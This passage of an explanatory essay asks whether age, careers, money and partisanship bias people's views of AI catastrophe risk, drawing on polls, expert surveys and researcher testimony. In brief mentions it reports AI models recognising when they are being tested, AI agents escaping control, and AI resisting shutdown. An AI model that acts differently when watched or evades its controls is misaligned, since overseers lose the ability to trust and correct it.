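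People's preferences may not follow their own life expectancy. Bostrom points out that an old man may prefer a later launch for the sake of a grandchild, and a young woman may prefer an earlier one because her parents are close to death. He thinks these effects might roughly cancel out. Others reject the whole approach. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. In *Full speed ahead* he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

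Some survey results fit the idea that older people have less to lose. Polls have found that adults under 30 worry more about AI than those over 60, and GovAI's oldest respondents were relatively open to high-level machine intelligence. But probably few of those respondents were thinking about a cure for ageing. Different stakes would be a better explanation than bias if old and young people gave the same probability of catastrophe, and if older people wanted faster progress only when they expected AI to prolong their lives.

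## Do career and money shape what AI researchers believe?

AI researchers' salaries and reputations depend on AI, and they often own shares in AI companies. Critics say these stakes bias researchers' judgement, but disagree about the direction. Some say developers play down the danger of AI because they profit from it. Others say safety researchers and certain companies exaggerate the danger to gain funding, status or favourable regulation.

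Executives who knowingly exaggerate the danger to sell products should sound more worried in public than in private, while those who knowingly hide it should sound less worried in public. Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic brought the argument to a wide audience, described the second pattern. According to the Turkish translation of his resignation thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press but voice their fears in private. He is only one witness, and internal messages would be better evidence. But even those would not reveal motivated reasoning, because people who have convinced themselves say the same things in private as in public.

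### Do developers play down the danger?

The strongest accusation against AI developers is that their interests bias what they sincerely believe, not that they lie. Their income and many of their friendships depend on AI, and they want to think of themselves as doing good. The evidence on whether AI will cause a catastrophe is ambiguous enough to allow a comforting interpretation.

Yet some people who profit from AI give high estimates. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". He evidently doesn't believe AI is safe despite his financial stake in it, although he might give a higher figure if he didn't run the company.

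Money could also distort employees' beliefs about whether their company reduces the risk of catastrophe. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the risks well but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they have to build the technology first. In an interview for Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, he described "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China that can help to justify pushing ahead. Suppose an employee puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% with her company in the race and 30% without it. She would then think her company makes everyone safer. But if an impartial look at the evidence would put the risk without her company at 22%, the company is adding to the danger. Her p(doom) is 25% in both cases, so a survey that measured only p(doom) would miss the bias.

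### Baptists and bootleggers

Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies, made the best-known version of the opposite accusation in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He borrows economists' distinction between "Baptists" and "bootleggers", which comes from the American prohibition of alcohol in the 1920s. Baptists supported the ban because they believed alcohol was destroying society, and bootleggers benefited because it removed their legal competition. In the AI debate, Andreessen's Baptists sincerely fear a catastrophe, while his bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation kept out start-ups and open-source software.

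Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, even when the Baptists are right. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 after the financial crisis. Reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the same banks later grew much larger.

He also thinks some apparent Baptists are bootleggers, and writes that AI safety researchers "are paid to be doomers". He suspects that people who build AI while warning about it want status, and quotes the mathematician John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer, who led the development of the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin."

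Andreessen accepts that people's arguments deserve an answer, not just an attack on their motives. He answers that AI is computer code and isn't alive, so it has no goals. Point Nine's *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten*, a reply on an investment firm's blog, objects that he mostly psychoanalyses worried people and that his short argument about AI itself rests on several questionable assumptions. The writer Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay, disputed one of its examples of people paid to attack AI. He noted that the researchers in question already worked at Stanford and that their project found many benefits as well as some causes for concern.

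A salary is also weak evidence about what caused a belief. People who already fear AI are more likely to apply for jobs in AI safety, just as people who expect great things from AI are more likely to invest in it. If making money from a view were enough to discredit it, we would have to discount Andreessen's optimism as well as a safety researcher's alarm.

Critics on the left make a related charge, that the warnings are advertising. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) argues that insiders who warn of extinction are presenting their own work as supremely important and deserving of enormous investment, and that this distracts from harm AI is already doing. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, likewise sees the warnings as a way to advertise the technology's power. Investors may hear them that way, but this marketing is risky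 for the company because politicians may hear the warnings too. In the week of Coxon's resignation, Senator Bernie Sanders was already proposing a ban on superintelligence.

### The charge against Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, applied the bootlegger argument to Anthropic. He accused the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture occurs when companies get regulators to serve their interests. Sacks said Anthropic was mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging start-ups.

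Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the attack, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei (2025) gave a fuller reply a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He pointed to Anthropic's support for SB 53, a Californian law that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety protocols and exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption, and that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them are its customers.

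The exemption is a good answer to the claim that this law was designed to crush start-ups, but a weaker answer to the general charge, because a large company can still gain an advantage over smaller rivals that the law covers. Suppose complying with a stricter law cost $10 million a year. That would be 2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but only about 0.015% for Anthropic, whose annual revenue was running at about $65 billion by August 2026. Start-ups can also be a large company's customers for some products and its competitors for others.

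Sacks repeated his charge that month. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones. Sacks answered that a regulatory agency would make AI models wait for approval and handicap the United States against China. Kahn thought this was a false choice, since restaurants and carmakers face plenty of regulation and still compete.

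By then the two men were arguing about the costs of a policy, which one can assess without knowing anyone's motives. Sacks could be right that Anthropic would gain from regulation even if Amodei was also right that the danger is large. The accusation has persisted. After Anthropic's first public share sale, Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, attributed part of the company's valuation of roughly $1.5 trillion to years of lobbying and frightening predictions.

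In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) points out that the company leaders who now warn about AI were doing so before they founded their companies, and many before they entered the field. If so, their shares cannot have created their belief that AI is dangerous. The shares could still help sustain it, for example by making a founder slower to accept reassuring evidence, but a critic who argues this concedes that the belief came before the company.

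### Bengio's change of mind

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has described from his own experience how a career can affect a researcher's view of AI's dangers. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he wrote that he had spent most of his career, which began in 1986, trying to understand the principles of intelligence. For most of that time he did not think about harmful uses, because the results seemed so far from human abilities. When industry took up his field, he focused on its potential benefits, such as in medicine and climate research, and helped write ethical guidelines.

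In 2019 he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book about losing control of AI. He understood the argument but did not absorb what it meant for his own career. He thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, and that nobody could design safety measures for systems that did not yet exist. He was glad that other people studied safety and went on with his own work, "somehow looking the other way".

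When ChatGPT was released in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him. GPT-4 then reasoned better still, apparently without any fundamental change in design. Bengio had been working for over two years on a method that might supply the kind of deliberate reasoning these systems lacked. He revised his forecast for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. He signed an open letter calling for caution, read more about safety, and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

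He says this was hard to accept because he had built his identity on doing something useful. Most people want to see themselves as good, he writes, so they tend to brush such thoughts aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments. After setting out the technical reasons, he mentions his grandchild, then 20 months old, who is "very present" in his thoughts. He says that on some days he wishes he could push the thought of catastrophe away.

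The grandchild is more prominent in a later version of the story. In *'Godfather of AI' Yoshua Bengio on why AI can behave unpredictably*, Pomeroy and Whiting call the turning point more emotional than intellectual. Bengio told them he had wondered whether the boy, then one, would have a life or live in a democracy in 20 years. The two versions are compatible, because evidence may have changed his forecast and love for the child may have made him act on it. The birth alone was clearly not enough, since the boy was born before ChatGPT came out and Bengio still began by looking for the chatbot's faults.

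His account contains signs of motivated reasoning, the clearest being his admission that he had understood Russell's argument and still looked away. But a strong prior could explain much of his account. He had watched AI systems fail for 30 years, so he had good reason to expect ChatGPT to fail too, and he changed his mind within months when it did better than he expected.

Bengio writes that cognitive biases "are most likely still involved" in his thinking, and he asks people on both sides to examine the emotions behind their certainty. His interests have also changed. He now has a project to build safer AI, supported by the non-profit LawZero, and a public reputation for warning about the danger. If he came to think he had exaggerated it, he would again have to question the value of his work.

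### A confession in the other direction

One person trained in mathematics and computer science, who had considered a career in AI safety, came to believe that bias had made them too worried about AI. They could already expect money, respect and enjoyable work, and felt that the only thing left to want was cosmic significance. If AI threatened humanity, their skills might help save the universe's future, so they had a strong reason to want the threat to be real.

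The same writer blamed two other errors that do not depend on wishful thinking. One was being misled by terms such as "self-driving car", which suggests a driver with intentions, whereas "pre-driven car" suggests a machine that follows its manufacturer's rules and fails when the rules do not fit. The other was a reluctance to consider extremely small probabilities, because people usually state probabilities as percentages and a figure with 30 zeros after the decimal point looks absurd. The writer then suggested that the chance that AI safety work is effective might be below 1 in 10⁵⁰. It is hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence, so noticing one bias may have led the writer to err in the other direction.

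In their confessions, Bengio and this writer both attribute their former view to their motives and their current view to better reasoning. People who have changed their minds may remember their old reasons as worse than they were.

They may also be wrong about what caused their beliefs. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed evidence that people often misidentify what influenced their judgements. In one study, passers-by examined four pairs of stockings and chose the best. The pairs were identical, but 40% of people chose the one on the far right and only 12% the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked about it, almost everyone denied it had mattered.

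Bengio's account is therefore more trustworthy about what happened than about why. He can say reliably that he read Russell's book years before he changed his mind, and others can check when he signed the letter. He has no special insight into how much his career delayed the change or his grandchild hastened it. The confessions show that such motives are plausible to the people who have them, and that they can favour either conclusion.

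### When researchers assign the motive

Experiments can show whether a role changes beliefs, because the experimenter decides who gets which role. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein described a series of them in 1997. Pairs of students read documents from a real lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist demanded $100,000 from a driver. One student in each pair, chosen at random, represented the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Before negotiating, each student privately guessed how much a judge who had read the same documents awarded, and earned a bonus for a close guess.

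Students on the motorcyclist's side guessed about $14,500 higher on average than students on the driver's side. They had no good reason to differ, since they all had the same documents and had been assigned their roles at random. The bonus gave them a reason to report what they believed.

In another experiment, some students learned their role before reading the documents and others only afterwards. Among those who knew their role from the start, 28% of pairs failed to reach a settlement, compared with 6% of the others. Learning their role first seems to have affected how they read the evidence, as Kunda's account predicts. When students first had to list the weaknesses in their own case, the failure rate fell from 35% to 4%.

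Peter Schwardmann, Egon Tripodi and Joël van der Weele found a similar effect in people with far more practice at seeing both sides. In a 2022 paper, they studied international debating competitions, where the organisers randomly assign debaters to argue for or against a motion. They asked debaters about facts relevant to the motion and paid them for accuracy. Debaters' factual beliefs moved towards the side they had to defend, and they became more confident in that side's position. Neither an hour of hearing the other side's arguments nor a tenfold increase in the payment for accuracy removed the effect, though it was smaller than in earlier laboratory studies.

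These results make both accusations against AI researchers more plausible. A company lobbyist who spends her days arguing that AI is safe may come to believe it, and so may a campaigner who spends his days arguing that AI is unsafe. Someone who first studies the dangers as an employee is like the students who knew their role before they read the documents, while someone who reached an estimate before taking the job is a little better protected from this bias.

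The experiments cannot show how large the effect is among AI researchers. A career lasts much longer than a debate and pays far more, which could strengthen the bias, but it also brings years of evidence and arguments from colleagues that could correct the bias. Researchers also choose their employers, whereas the students and debaters did not choose their sides.

### Comparing researchers by employer

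One obvious test is to compare the estimates of researchers at AI companies with those of academics. Alexander claims that experts without ties to big companies are just as concerned as those with them. He cites AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics. Over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted AI safety research prioritized more.

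This is good evidence that many people who own no shares in AI companies are also alarmed. To show that the two groups are equally concerned, Alexander would also need a figure for company researchers who answered the same question. A limited search found no survey that breaks down estimates of extinction risk by employer.

Some researchers suspect that the surveys themselves are biased. AI Impacts has received money from organisations that promote effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good and treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports complaints that this funding affected the questions in the 2023 survey. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part because he thought many questions assumed a "doomer" perspective. Katja Grace, who leads research at AI Impacts,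 replied that at least one survey should ask about extinction, and that she had written about the arguments against expecting it.

Refusals like Dietterich's could matter more than the funding. The organisers invited about 20,000 researchers, and 2,778 (about 14%) answered. If sceptics were more likely to refuse, the survey overstated the profession's concern. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored her invitation, suspects that junior researchers and people keen to be heard were more likely to respond. That could skew the result in either direction.

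Even a survey that every researcher answered could not show that employers change people's minds, because people choose employers partly based on their own views. Jacob Coxon, for example, joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in May 2026, reportedly because he believed it was more transparent about safety (Mint, *Who is Jacob Coxon?*). He left after a few months because he decided that even safety work there would make him complicit in a race. A survey would have recorded his worries under OpenAI in April, Anthropic in June and neither company in October.

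Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 80 put the risk at 5% and 20 put it at 30%, for an average of 10%. If ten of the more worried researchers leave for a safety organisation, the company's average falls to 7.8%. A survey would then show a gap of 22 points between those who left and those who stayed, although nobody had changed their estimate. Anthropic may have the opposite pattern, since its reputation for caution attracts worried people. Averaging all AI companies together would hide both patterns.

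A better study would survey the same researchers before and after they changed jobs. Researchers could also compare employees who joined the same company shortly before and shortly after a funding round that raised its share price. The two groups would have similar work and colleagues, but the earlier group would have much more money at stake. If the groups gave different estimates of danger, differences in knowledge would be an unlikely explanation.

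### Giving up money

People who suspect a speaker's motives often look for signs that the speaker gave something up. Coxon resigned after four months at Anthropic, two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep. He told Mills that he had nothing left to gain from raising the company's valuation. Other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first and presumably kept their shares.

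Coxon gave up shares by leaving before they vested, which is good evidence that he means what he says. Suppose someone initially thinks he is equally likely to be sincere or pretending. If a sincere person in his position had a 5% chance of leaving that early and a pretender had a 0.5% chance, the likelihood ratio is 10, and the probability that he is sincere rises from 50% to 91%.

Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, however. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports that the Stanford political scientist Robert Reich pressed him about them at a public event. Coxon agreed that the shares were "blood money", said he liked money, and admitted that giving them up would put him on higher moral ground. He also said he was not sure he had been right to leave Anthropic, because he might have done more good by staying to work on safety. Resigning also brought him attention, with more than 115 million views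 for his post. Still, none of this makes it likely that he was staging a sacrifice to gain credibility, since someone doing that would probably have given a better answer about the shares.

We can infer much less from his sincerity about whether he is right. Coxon told New York City's council that on the current path humanity is more likely than not to lose control of AI, and that this could end in extinction, according to The Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). Someone who believed this would have resigned just as readily whether their reasons were good or bad.

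A single resignation is also likely whether or not the danger is real. Suppose 1,000 researchers work at the leading companies, and each has a 2% chance of resigning in protest if a catastrophe is coming and a 1% chance if it isn't. At least one resignation is then almost certain in both cases, so the news that someone has resigned is almost no evidence either way (its likelihood ratio is about 1). The number of resignations would be more informative, since the expected number is 20 in the first case and 10 in the second, but nobody knows the real rates.

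Coxon's observations at work are better evidence about AI than the fact that he gave up shares. He told Mills that models now recognise when they are being tested, and that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. The first is a reason for concern and the second is mildly reassuring. Other researchers can check both observations, which would be equally strong evidence if he had stayed another two months and kept his shares.

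## Do party and group loyalties explain who fears AI?

Loyalty to a political party might explain people's beliefs about the dangers of AI where salary cannot, since most people have never worked for an AI company. Kahan's gun-ban experiment suggests that people read numbers less accurately when the result conflicts with their side's views, but he expects this only where a belief has become a sign of belonging to a group. Fear of AI was not a sign of party membership in the United States in 2023, when Republicans and Democrats were about equally afraid. A gap has opened since then, and party loyalty is only one possible reason.

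Members of a group can also agree because they have seen the same evidence, or because people with a certain temperament were more likely to join. Or they may share a worldview, meaning general assumptions about things like how easily societies collapse or how far governments can be trusted. People can agree for any of these reasons without wanting to reach a particular conclusion.

### What Democrats and Republicans think

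In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life (Anderson and Bishop, 2025, *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*). In a separate survey that March, 54% of Republicans but only 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. By contrast, 54% of Democrats trusted the European Union to regulate AI, compared with a third of Republicans.

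Pew asked how concerned people were about AI and whether they trusted the government to regulate it, so its results don't show whether the parties agree about the danger or disagree about policy. People can be concerned about AI because pupils use it to cheat. A Democrat who doubts that the government will regulate AI well may want stricter rules than a Republican who trusts it to. Republicans also held the White House at the time, so the question about trust partly measured what people thought of the president.

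A Politico survey of 2,064 adults, run by the research firm Public First in September 2026, asked about both the danger of AI and policy. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) divides the answers by how people voted in 2024. On each side, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. Another 26% on the left and 17% on the right saw a "significant" risk, and 29% and 27% saw a "moderate" one. In total, 72% on the left and 61% on the right saw at least a moderate risk, so the two sides agree less about the danger than The Blaze suggests. On policy, 58% on the left and 44% on the right wanted to pause AI development. The poll is too small to show whether the 14-point gap on a pause is really larger than the 11-point gap on danger.

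Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary that 63% of Americans think AI could destroy humanity one day. That figure includes the 26% who chose "moderate", which could mean a 1% risk to one person and a 30% risk to another.

The parties were further apart in a newer poll of 2,545 adults, which ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos conducted between 9 and 13 October. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of human extinction from AI. The parties differed more on policy, with 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thinking the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI. Chance could account for some of the difference between this 26-point gap and the 16-point gap on extinction risk.

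Party gaps on AI policy vary widely by question. The table adds figures from The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AJC poll* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Fox News (2026) and Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*.

| View on policy | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government is doing too little to regulate AI (October 2026) | 80% | 54% | The Pulse of NH |
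| The government should do more, instead of companies regulating themselves (Georgia only, October 2026) | 82% | 61% | The Atlanta Journal-Constitution |
| The government has done too little (early 2026) | 77% | 53% | Annenberg Public Policy Center |
| The US should coordinate with other countries (May 2026) | about 60% | about 40% | Fox News |
| Protecting the public interest should be a priority (May 2026) | 83% | 77% | Fox News |
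| AI should be regulated (February 2026) | 56% | 61% | Axios |

Republicans and Democrats gave similar answers when pollsters asked about regulation or public protection in general, and in the Vanderbilt poll Republicans were slightly more in favour. The large gaps appeared when pollsters mentioned foreign governments or the current government's record. A Republican who says the government has done enough may be defending President Trump rather than expressing a view about AI.

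The parties seem to differ somewhat more on AI policy than on how dangerous AI is, but they do differ on both. Most people in both parties want more regulation than there is now.

### How the gap opened

Three years earlier, the parties either agreed or differed in the opposite direction. In July 2023, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023), three in four people in each party thought AI could eventually threaten human existence. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that year, reported by Business Insider, 70% of Trump's voters saw a risk to civilisation, compared with 60% of Joe Biden's.

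YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI would end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in 2026, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, from 45% to 44%. Polls on the speed of AI development show a similar divergence over a few months. In May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too fast. An October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC put the figures at about three quarters and about half, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. The two pollsters used different samples, so the real change may have been smaller.

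A fixed difference in temperament can't explain this. If liberals were simply more anxious than conservatives, they would also have been more afraid of AI in 2023. A lasting difference in ideology, such as liberals' stronger preference for regulation, can't explain it on its own.

Party leaders may have caused some of the change. By October 2026 Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", and Bernie Sanders, a senator popular on the left, had proposed banning superintelligence. People often adopt their party's position without noticing. In experiments published in 2003, the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed liberal and conservative students a welfare policy and told some of them which party supported it. Those students mostly followed their own party, even when this meant liberals backed a harsh policy and conservatives a generous one. They believed they had judged the policy on its content.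 However, Cohen measured support for a policy, and a leader's opinion may have less effect on people's estimates of a probability.

In the October poll by ABC News and its partners, 80% of Republicans who identified with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, compared with 49% of other Republicans. Loyalty to Trump clearly goes with approval of his AI policy. If MAGA Republicans also saw much less risk of extinction than other Republicans of the same age and education, loyalty would more plausibly explain the gap in fear.

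Democrats may also have an honest reason to see more danger under a government they distrust. Suppose Kim, a Democrat, and Leo, a Republican, agree that the risk of catastrophe is 5% if the government supervises AI well and 20% if it does so badly. Kim thinks there is a 20% chance of good supervision, so her overall estimate is

0.2 × 5% + 0.8 × 20% = 17%.

Leo thinks there is a 60% chance of good supervision, so his estimate is 11%. They agree about AI and disagree only about the government. Many Americans seem to differ in this way. According to CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, most Democrats and independents doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use of AI, while Republicans are divided.

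Under a Democratic president, Kim's estimate might fall below Leo's without either learning anything new about AI. Loyalty could produce the same reversal. To distinguish loyalty from trust in the government, a pollster could ask people to estimate the risk twice, once assuming the government supervises AI well and once assuming it supervises AI badly. Kim and Leo would agree on both estimates. If Democrats and Republicans still differed on both, trust in the government couldn't fully explain the gap.

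Liberals and conservatives may also have received different news. In the summer and autumn of 2026, AI companies disclosed several cases of AI agents escaping control. A liberal who read about all of them would have had more reason to raise her estimate of AI risk than a conservative who read about none.

Whatever caused the gap, party is a poor guide to what any particular person believes. In the October poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. In a group with equal numbers of each, guessing that every Democrat and no Republican saw a high risk would be right 58% of the time, while guessing that nobody did would be right 68% of the time. In data from October 2025, Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no statistically significant effect on overall concern about AI, and that its full statistical model explained only 8% of the variation between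 people.

AI may also have been too minor an issue for people to feel much pressure from their party. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. More than a quarter thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A voter who doesn't care much about an issue risks little by disagreeing with her friends about it. That may have changed since the September warnings.

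Age complicates the comparison between parties, because young Americans tend to lean Democratic. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more concerned about AI than people aged 60 or over. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 thought AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or over. Age could therefore explain part of the gap between parties. But in YouGov's May survey, 79% of people aged 65 or over said AI was moving too fast, compared with 64% of those under 30. Young people may dislike AI more but be less troubled by its speed, or opinions may have shifted during the summer.

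### Doubting a problem because of its remedy

People can also doubt a danger because they dislike the proposed solutions. *Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested this idea in four studies, three about the environment and one about crime.

In one experiment, Republicans and Democrats read a statement from the United Nations' climate panel about rising temperatures. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, and others about one based on the free market and new technology. Among Republicans, 22% agreed with the climate science when the remedy was regulation, compared with 55% when it was the free market. The remedy made no such difference to Democrats. In the study of crime, however, supporters of gun control played down how often violent burglaries happen when the proposed remedy was to loosen gun laws.

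Campbell said in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014) that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem." He told VICE News that this effect, called solution aversion, comes from personal ideology rather than group membership. If so, it differs from party loyalty. A libertarian who despises both parties could still doubt climate change because she hates carbon taxes.

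Different prior beliefs can't easily explain the result, because the remedy varied while the climate evidence stayed the same. But readers may have had an honest reason to react to the remedy. Republicans may have taken a call for regulation as a sign that left-wing campaigners wrote the text, and so trusted the rest of it less, much as Carla distrusts alarming reports from AI companies.

The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose Nora thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe in which she would lose 300 units, and she expects a licensing law to remove 20% of that risk. The law would be worth 0.05 × 0.20 × 300 = 3 units to her. She dislikes bureaucracy so much that she would lose 4 units by living under the law, so she can reasonably oppose it and keep her estimate at 5%. If her dislike leads her to lower the estimate to 2%, she makes the opposite mistake to Ben, who counted his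 stakes twice. She had already counted her dislike in the 4 units, and now it has lowered the probability as well.

Polls don't show whether many people make this mistake. Solution aversion affects people who dislike the solution, and more than half of Republicans want more regulation of AI, so it could strongly affect only a minority of them. It also doesn't fit well with opinion in 2023, when most people already favoured federal regulation of AI and conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals. The remedies under discussion have since become more drastic, and now include a complete ban on superintelligence. This change might have kept conservatives' concern from rising along with liberals', but Trump's dismissal of the warnings might also have done so.

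An experimenter could test for solution aversion by giving everyone the same description of an AI system that had evaded its controls. Half would read that the expert who found the problem recommends a federal licensing agency, and half that he recommends making companies buy insurance against the harm they cause. All would then estimate the risk of catastrophe. To stop participants from inferring anything about the expert's politics, the text could say he chose between the two remedies by tossing a coin. If conservatives who read about the agency gave lower estimates than conservatives who read about insurance, that would be good evidence of solution aversion. For liberals, the unwelcome remedy might be military control of AI companies.

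AI researchers have a more personal reason for such aversion, because the proposed remedy is often a pause in their own work. Someone who would lose ten years of research may find it easier to believe that the danger is small than to argue that it is real but a pause isn't worth it.

People might also see more danger in a problem when they like the proposed remedy. In the October ABC poll, 81% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their community. In Georgia, opponents' main reasons included environmental damage and the use of water and electricity. People who already want to stop construction for those reasons gain another argument if AI might end humanity. This is speculation, because Campbell and Kay studied only unwelcome remedies, but critics who accuse conservatives of solution aversion should consider whether they are prone to the reverse.

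### Two camps among experts

AI experts also form camps, though not by political party. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with graduate training or professional experience in machine learning. Respondents rated how much they agreed with nine statements about AI, and their answers tended to cluster into two views.

People with the first view see AI as a tool that humans can control. They tended to agree that future AI will have no goals of its own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. People with the second view expect advanced AI to be an agent that humans may be unable to control. They tended to agree that such AI will develop drives for self-preservation and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The first group also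 wanted AI that surpasses the best human scientists to be built sooner.

These beliefs about AI support each other, so the fact that the answers cluster is not evidence of loyalty. If AI will never have goals of its own, it won't resist being switched off, and a catastrophe is less likely. Clustering is more suspicious when the beliefs have no logical connection. For example, Americans who agree about gun control often agree about how fast the climate will warm, though the two questions have little to do with each other.

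One question in Field's survey can test whether experts adopt a whole package of opinions from their camp. He asked whether some AI systems, now or in the future, might have a welfare of their own that people should care about, which has little to do with whether they are dangerous. If experts were adopting a package, one would expect it to include this belief, but the belief was only weakly related to the others. Overall, 57% agreed with it.

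The two camps also overlap. About 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. These experts may think the danger is smaller than the most worried people claim but still large enough to work on. Only 17% agreed that safety work often slows important progress and wastes time.

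These percentages may not represent the whole profession. Field emailed 1,090 people and about 10% answered, and people already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer. Most of the safety researchers came from the Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey. There were very few of them, perhaps only seven, judging by the average scores Field reports. The contrast between safety researchers and other experts is therefore much less certain than the clusters, which come from the whole sample.

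### Does knowledge lead to concern?

The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Of all the experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being switched off. Among experts who knew scalable oversight well (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), only 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

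Field suggests that some experts may be sceptical because they don't know the research, not because they have rejected it. If he is right, the camps disagree partly because they have seen different arguments, and reading more would make sceptics more concerned.

Fear of AI could also be what leads people to learn about it. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, while those who find the first few arguments weak stop reading. An atheist may know less theology than a priest, but this doesn't show that more theology would convert him. Some of the terms are also a community's vocabulary. Someone who knows the phrase "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal to build AI that does what a wiser humanity would want, has probably spent time among people who worry about AI, and may worry because of their influence rather than because of the idea.

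The most concerned experts in Field's data were slightly less familiar with technical ideas in machine learning, so sceptics could make the same accusation in reverse and say that safety researchers worry because they don't understand how the systems work. The link between familiarity and concern is weak in any case. The correlation between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate the risks was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for only about 5% of the variation in answers.

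Field also ran a small experiment. Each participant read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about technology, including a passage on AI by Stuart Russell, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Afterwards the experts were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was not statistically significant. This counts a little against the idea that sceptics only need to hear the arguments. But only 87 people continued past the reading, and five minutes with one text can't replace months of study. A more informative study would offer a long course on AI safety to more experts than it had places for, choose the participants by lottery, and compare their estimates a year later with those of the experts who weren't chosen.

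### Forecasters who tried to persuade each other

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gave people much more time to exchange arguments in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About 170 people took part (Clancy, 2024, *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*). Half were superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts, and half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

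The superforecasters and experts answered 59 questions, first alone and then after discussion in separate groups. The organisers next merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts and asked for new forecasts after they had debated. Finally, everyone saw the other groups' forecasts and discussions and could revise their own forecasts again. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and in some cases for predicting other participants' answers. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

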